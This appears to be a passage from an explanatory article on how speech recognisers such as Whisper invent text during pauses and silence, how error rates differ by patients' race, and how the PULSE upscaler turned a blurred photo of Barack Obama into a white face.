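The 2020 figures are out of date. Google, for example, had introduced a new speech model by the end of 2023. But the gap remained after at least some of the changes. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested speech recognition on conversations between nurses and patients at home. With Amazon's general transcription service, the median error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. These rates are higher than those from 2020, but they don't show that the technology got worse, because home visits are noisier than research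 interviews.

### Sentences that nobody said

Newer speech recognisers make fewer ordinary errors but can invent whole sentences. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper in spring 2023. The speakers were Americans with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group without it. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text, usually after accurately transcribed speech. When one speaker was retelling *Cinderella*, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" After another mentioned being scared of traffic, it added something about homeless men.

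The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful because these passages described violence, made up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a broadcaster. To find candidates, they ran each recording through the system twice and looked for passages that changed. They would have missed any invention that came out the same both times, so the 1.4% figure is probably too low.

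Whisper invented text in 1.7% of transcripts for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Matching the two groups on age, education and other characteristics left a similar gap, 1.8% against 1.1%. Pauses are a likely reason. On average, 41% of a recording contained no speech if the speaker had aphasia, compared with 15% in the control group. The researchers estimate that this difference alone would raise the odds of invented text by about 28%. Whisper is trained to write fluent text and has little speech to work from during a long pause, so it could produce this gap without having learned anything about aphasia.

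By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated it, Whisper invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings where it had done so before. Nine of the 12 were of people with aphasia. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented no text for any of the 187, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. However, the comparison was unfair to Whisper because they had chosen the recordings for which it had invented text. Google's system might invent text for other recordings that Whisper transcribes without doing so.

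Later evidence suggests the problem is more general. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four other recent speech recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for 25% to 36% of audio files that contained only noise.

Whisper is still widely used. Its large-v3 version is downloaded about 4.6 million times a month, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). When Zolkepli played it 42 clips of an empty room, it wrote words for 62% of them. It did the same for 97% of music clips. Other tests of the same model give different rates. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 87% on recordings without speech, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier result of 40%. The rate depends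 on which clips are used and whether a lone full stop counts as text. These figures can't be compared with the 1.4%, which came from recordings of people talking.

Zolkepli's explanation is that Whisper's decoder is a language model conditioned on audio, so learned text patterns largely determine its output when the audio contains little evidence. Translation systems that add insults may fail similarly when the source text has little influence on the next word.

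Further training can reduce this fault, but it can also make the model miss real speech. One Malaysian version of Whisper, trained partly on noise, wrote words for only 17% of the silent clips, but it also recovered just 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the original. It had learned to write less whether or not anyone was speaking. Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper both on silence and on synthetic speech containing the phrases it tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". His best version wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases. On real recordings without voices, it still wrote words 48% of the time, down from nearly 100%.

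These tests use silence, music and noise, so they don't show whether transcripts of people with aphasia still contain more invented text than other people's. A version that too readily outputs no text could also harm people with aphasia, by omitting their halting speech instead of adding invented words to it.

### A blurred photograph of Barack Obama

Whisper breaks its constraint when it transcribes silence as words. In 2020, an image program called PULSE produced a biased result even though it satisfied its constraint.

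Sachit Menon and colleagues at Duke University designed PULSE to turn a tiny, blurred picture of a face into a large, sharp one. It doesn't sharpen the picture directly. It searches among the faces that StyleGAN, an image generator trained on photographs from the website Flickr, is able to produce. If $x$ is the small picture, $G(z)$ the face that the generator makes from a list of numbers $z$, and $D$ the operation of shrinking an image, PULSE adjusts $z$ to make

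$$\lVert D(G(z)) - x \rVert$$

as small as possible. It accepts a face only if the shrunken version matches the input almost exactly.

In June 2020, a Twitter user gave PULSE a pixelated but easily recognisable photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned a sharp picture of a white man. The picture passed the program's own test because shrinking it would produce nearly the same pixels as the original input.

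Many different enlarged pictures can pass the test. PULSE can enlarge a picture from 16 × 16 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024. Each original pixel then has to match roughly the average of a block of 4,096 new pixels (64 × 64), so only 256 averages constrain more than a million new pixels. An average brightness of 100 fits a block in which every pixel is 100, or one in which half are 60 and half are 140. Similarly, a medium brown can come from dark skin in bright light or from lighter skin in shadow.

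The generator, which was trained mostly on pictures of white people, fills in the rest. Suppose that it generates white faces nine times as often as Black faces, and that a Black face is three times as likely as a white face to produce a particular set of pixels. The odds are still 3 to 1 in favour of a white face. PULSE doesn't calculate such odds, but it searches among mostly white faces and stops at a good match, so it can also favour white faces. Similarly, when the small French translation system wrote "his" for a female baker, the source did contain evidence that she was female, but it was too weak to outweigh what the system had learned in training.

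A person who knew Obama's face could see at once that the result was wrong. With a stranger's face, a viewer could check the result only against the input pixels, which it matches. Menon and colleagues acknowledged that PULSE produced white faces much more often than others, and thought the generator's training pictures were the likely reason. They also stressed that its faces are imaginary and can't be used to identify anyone.
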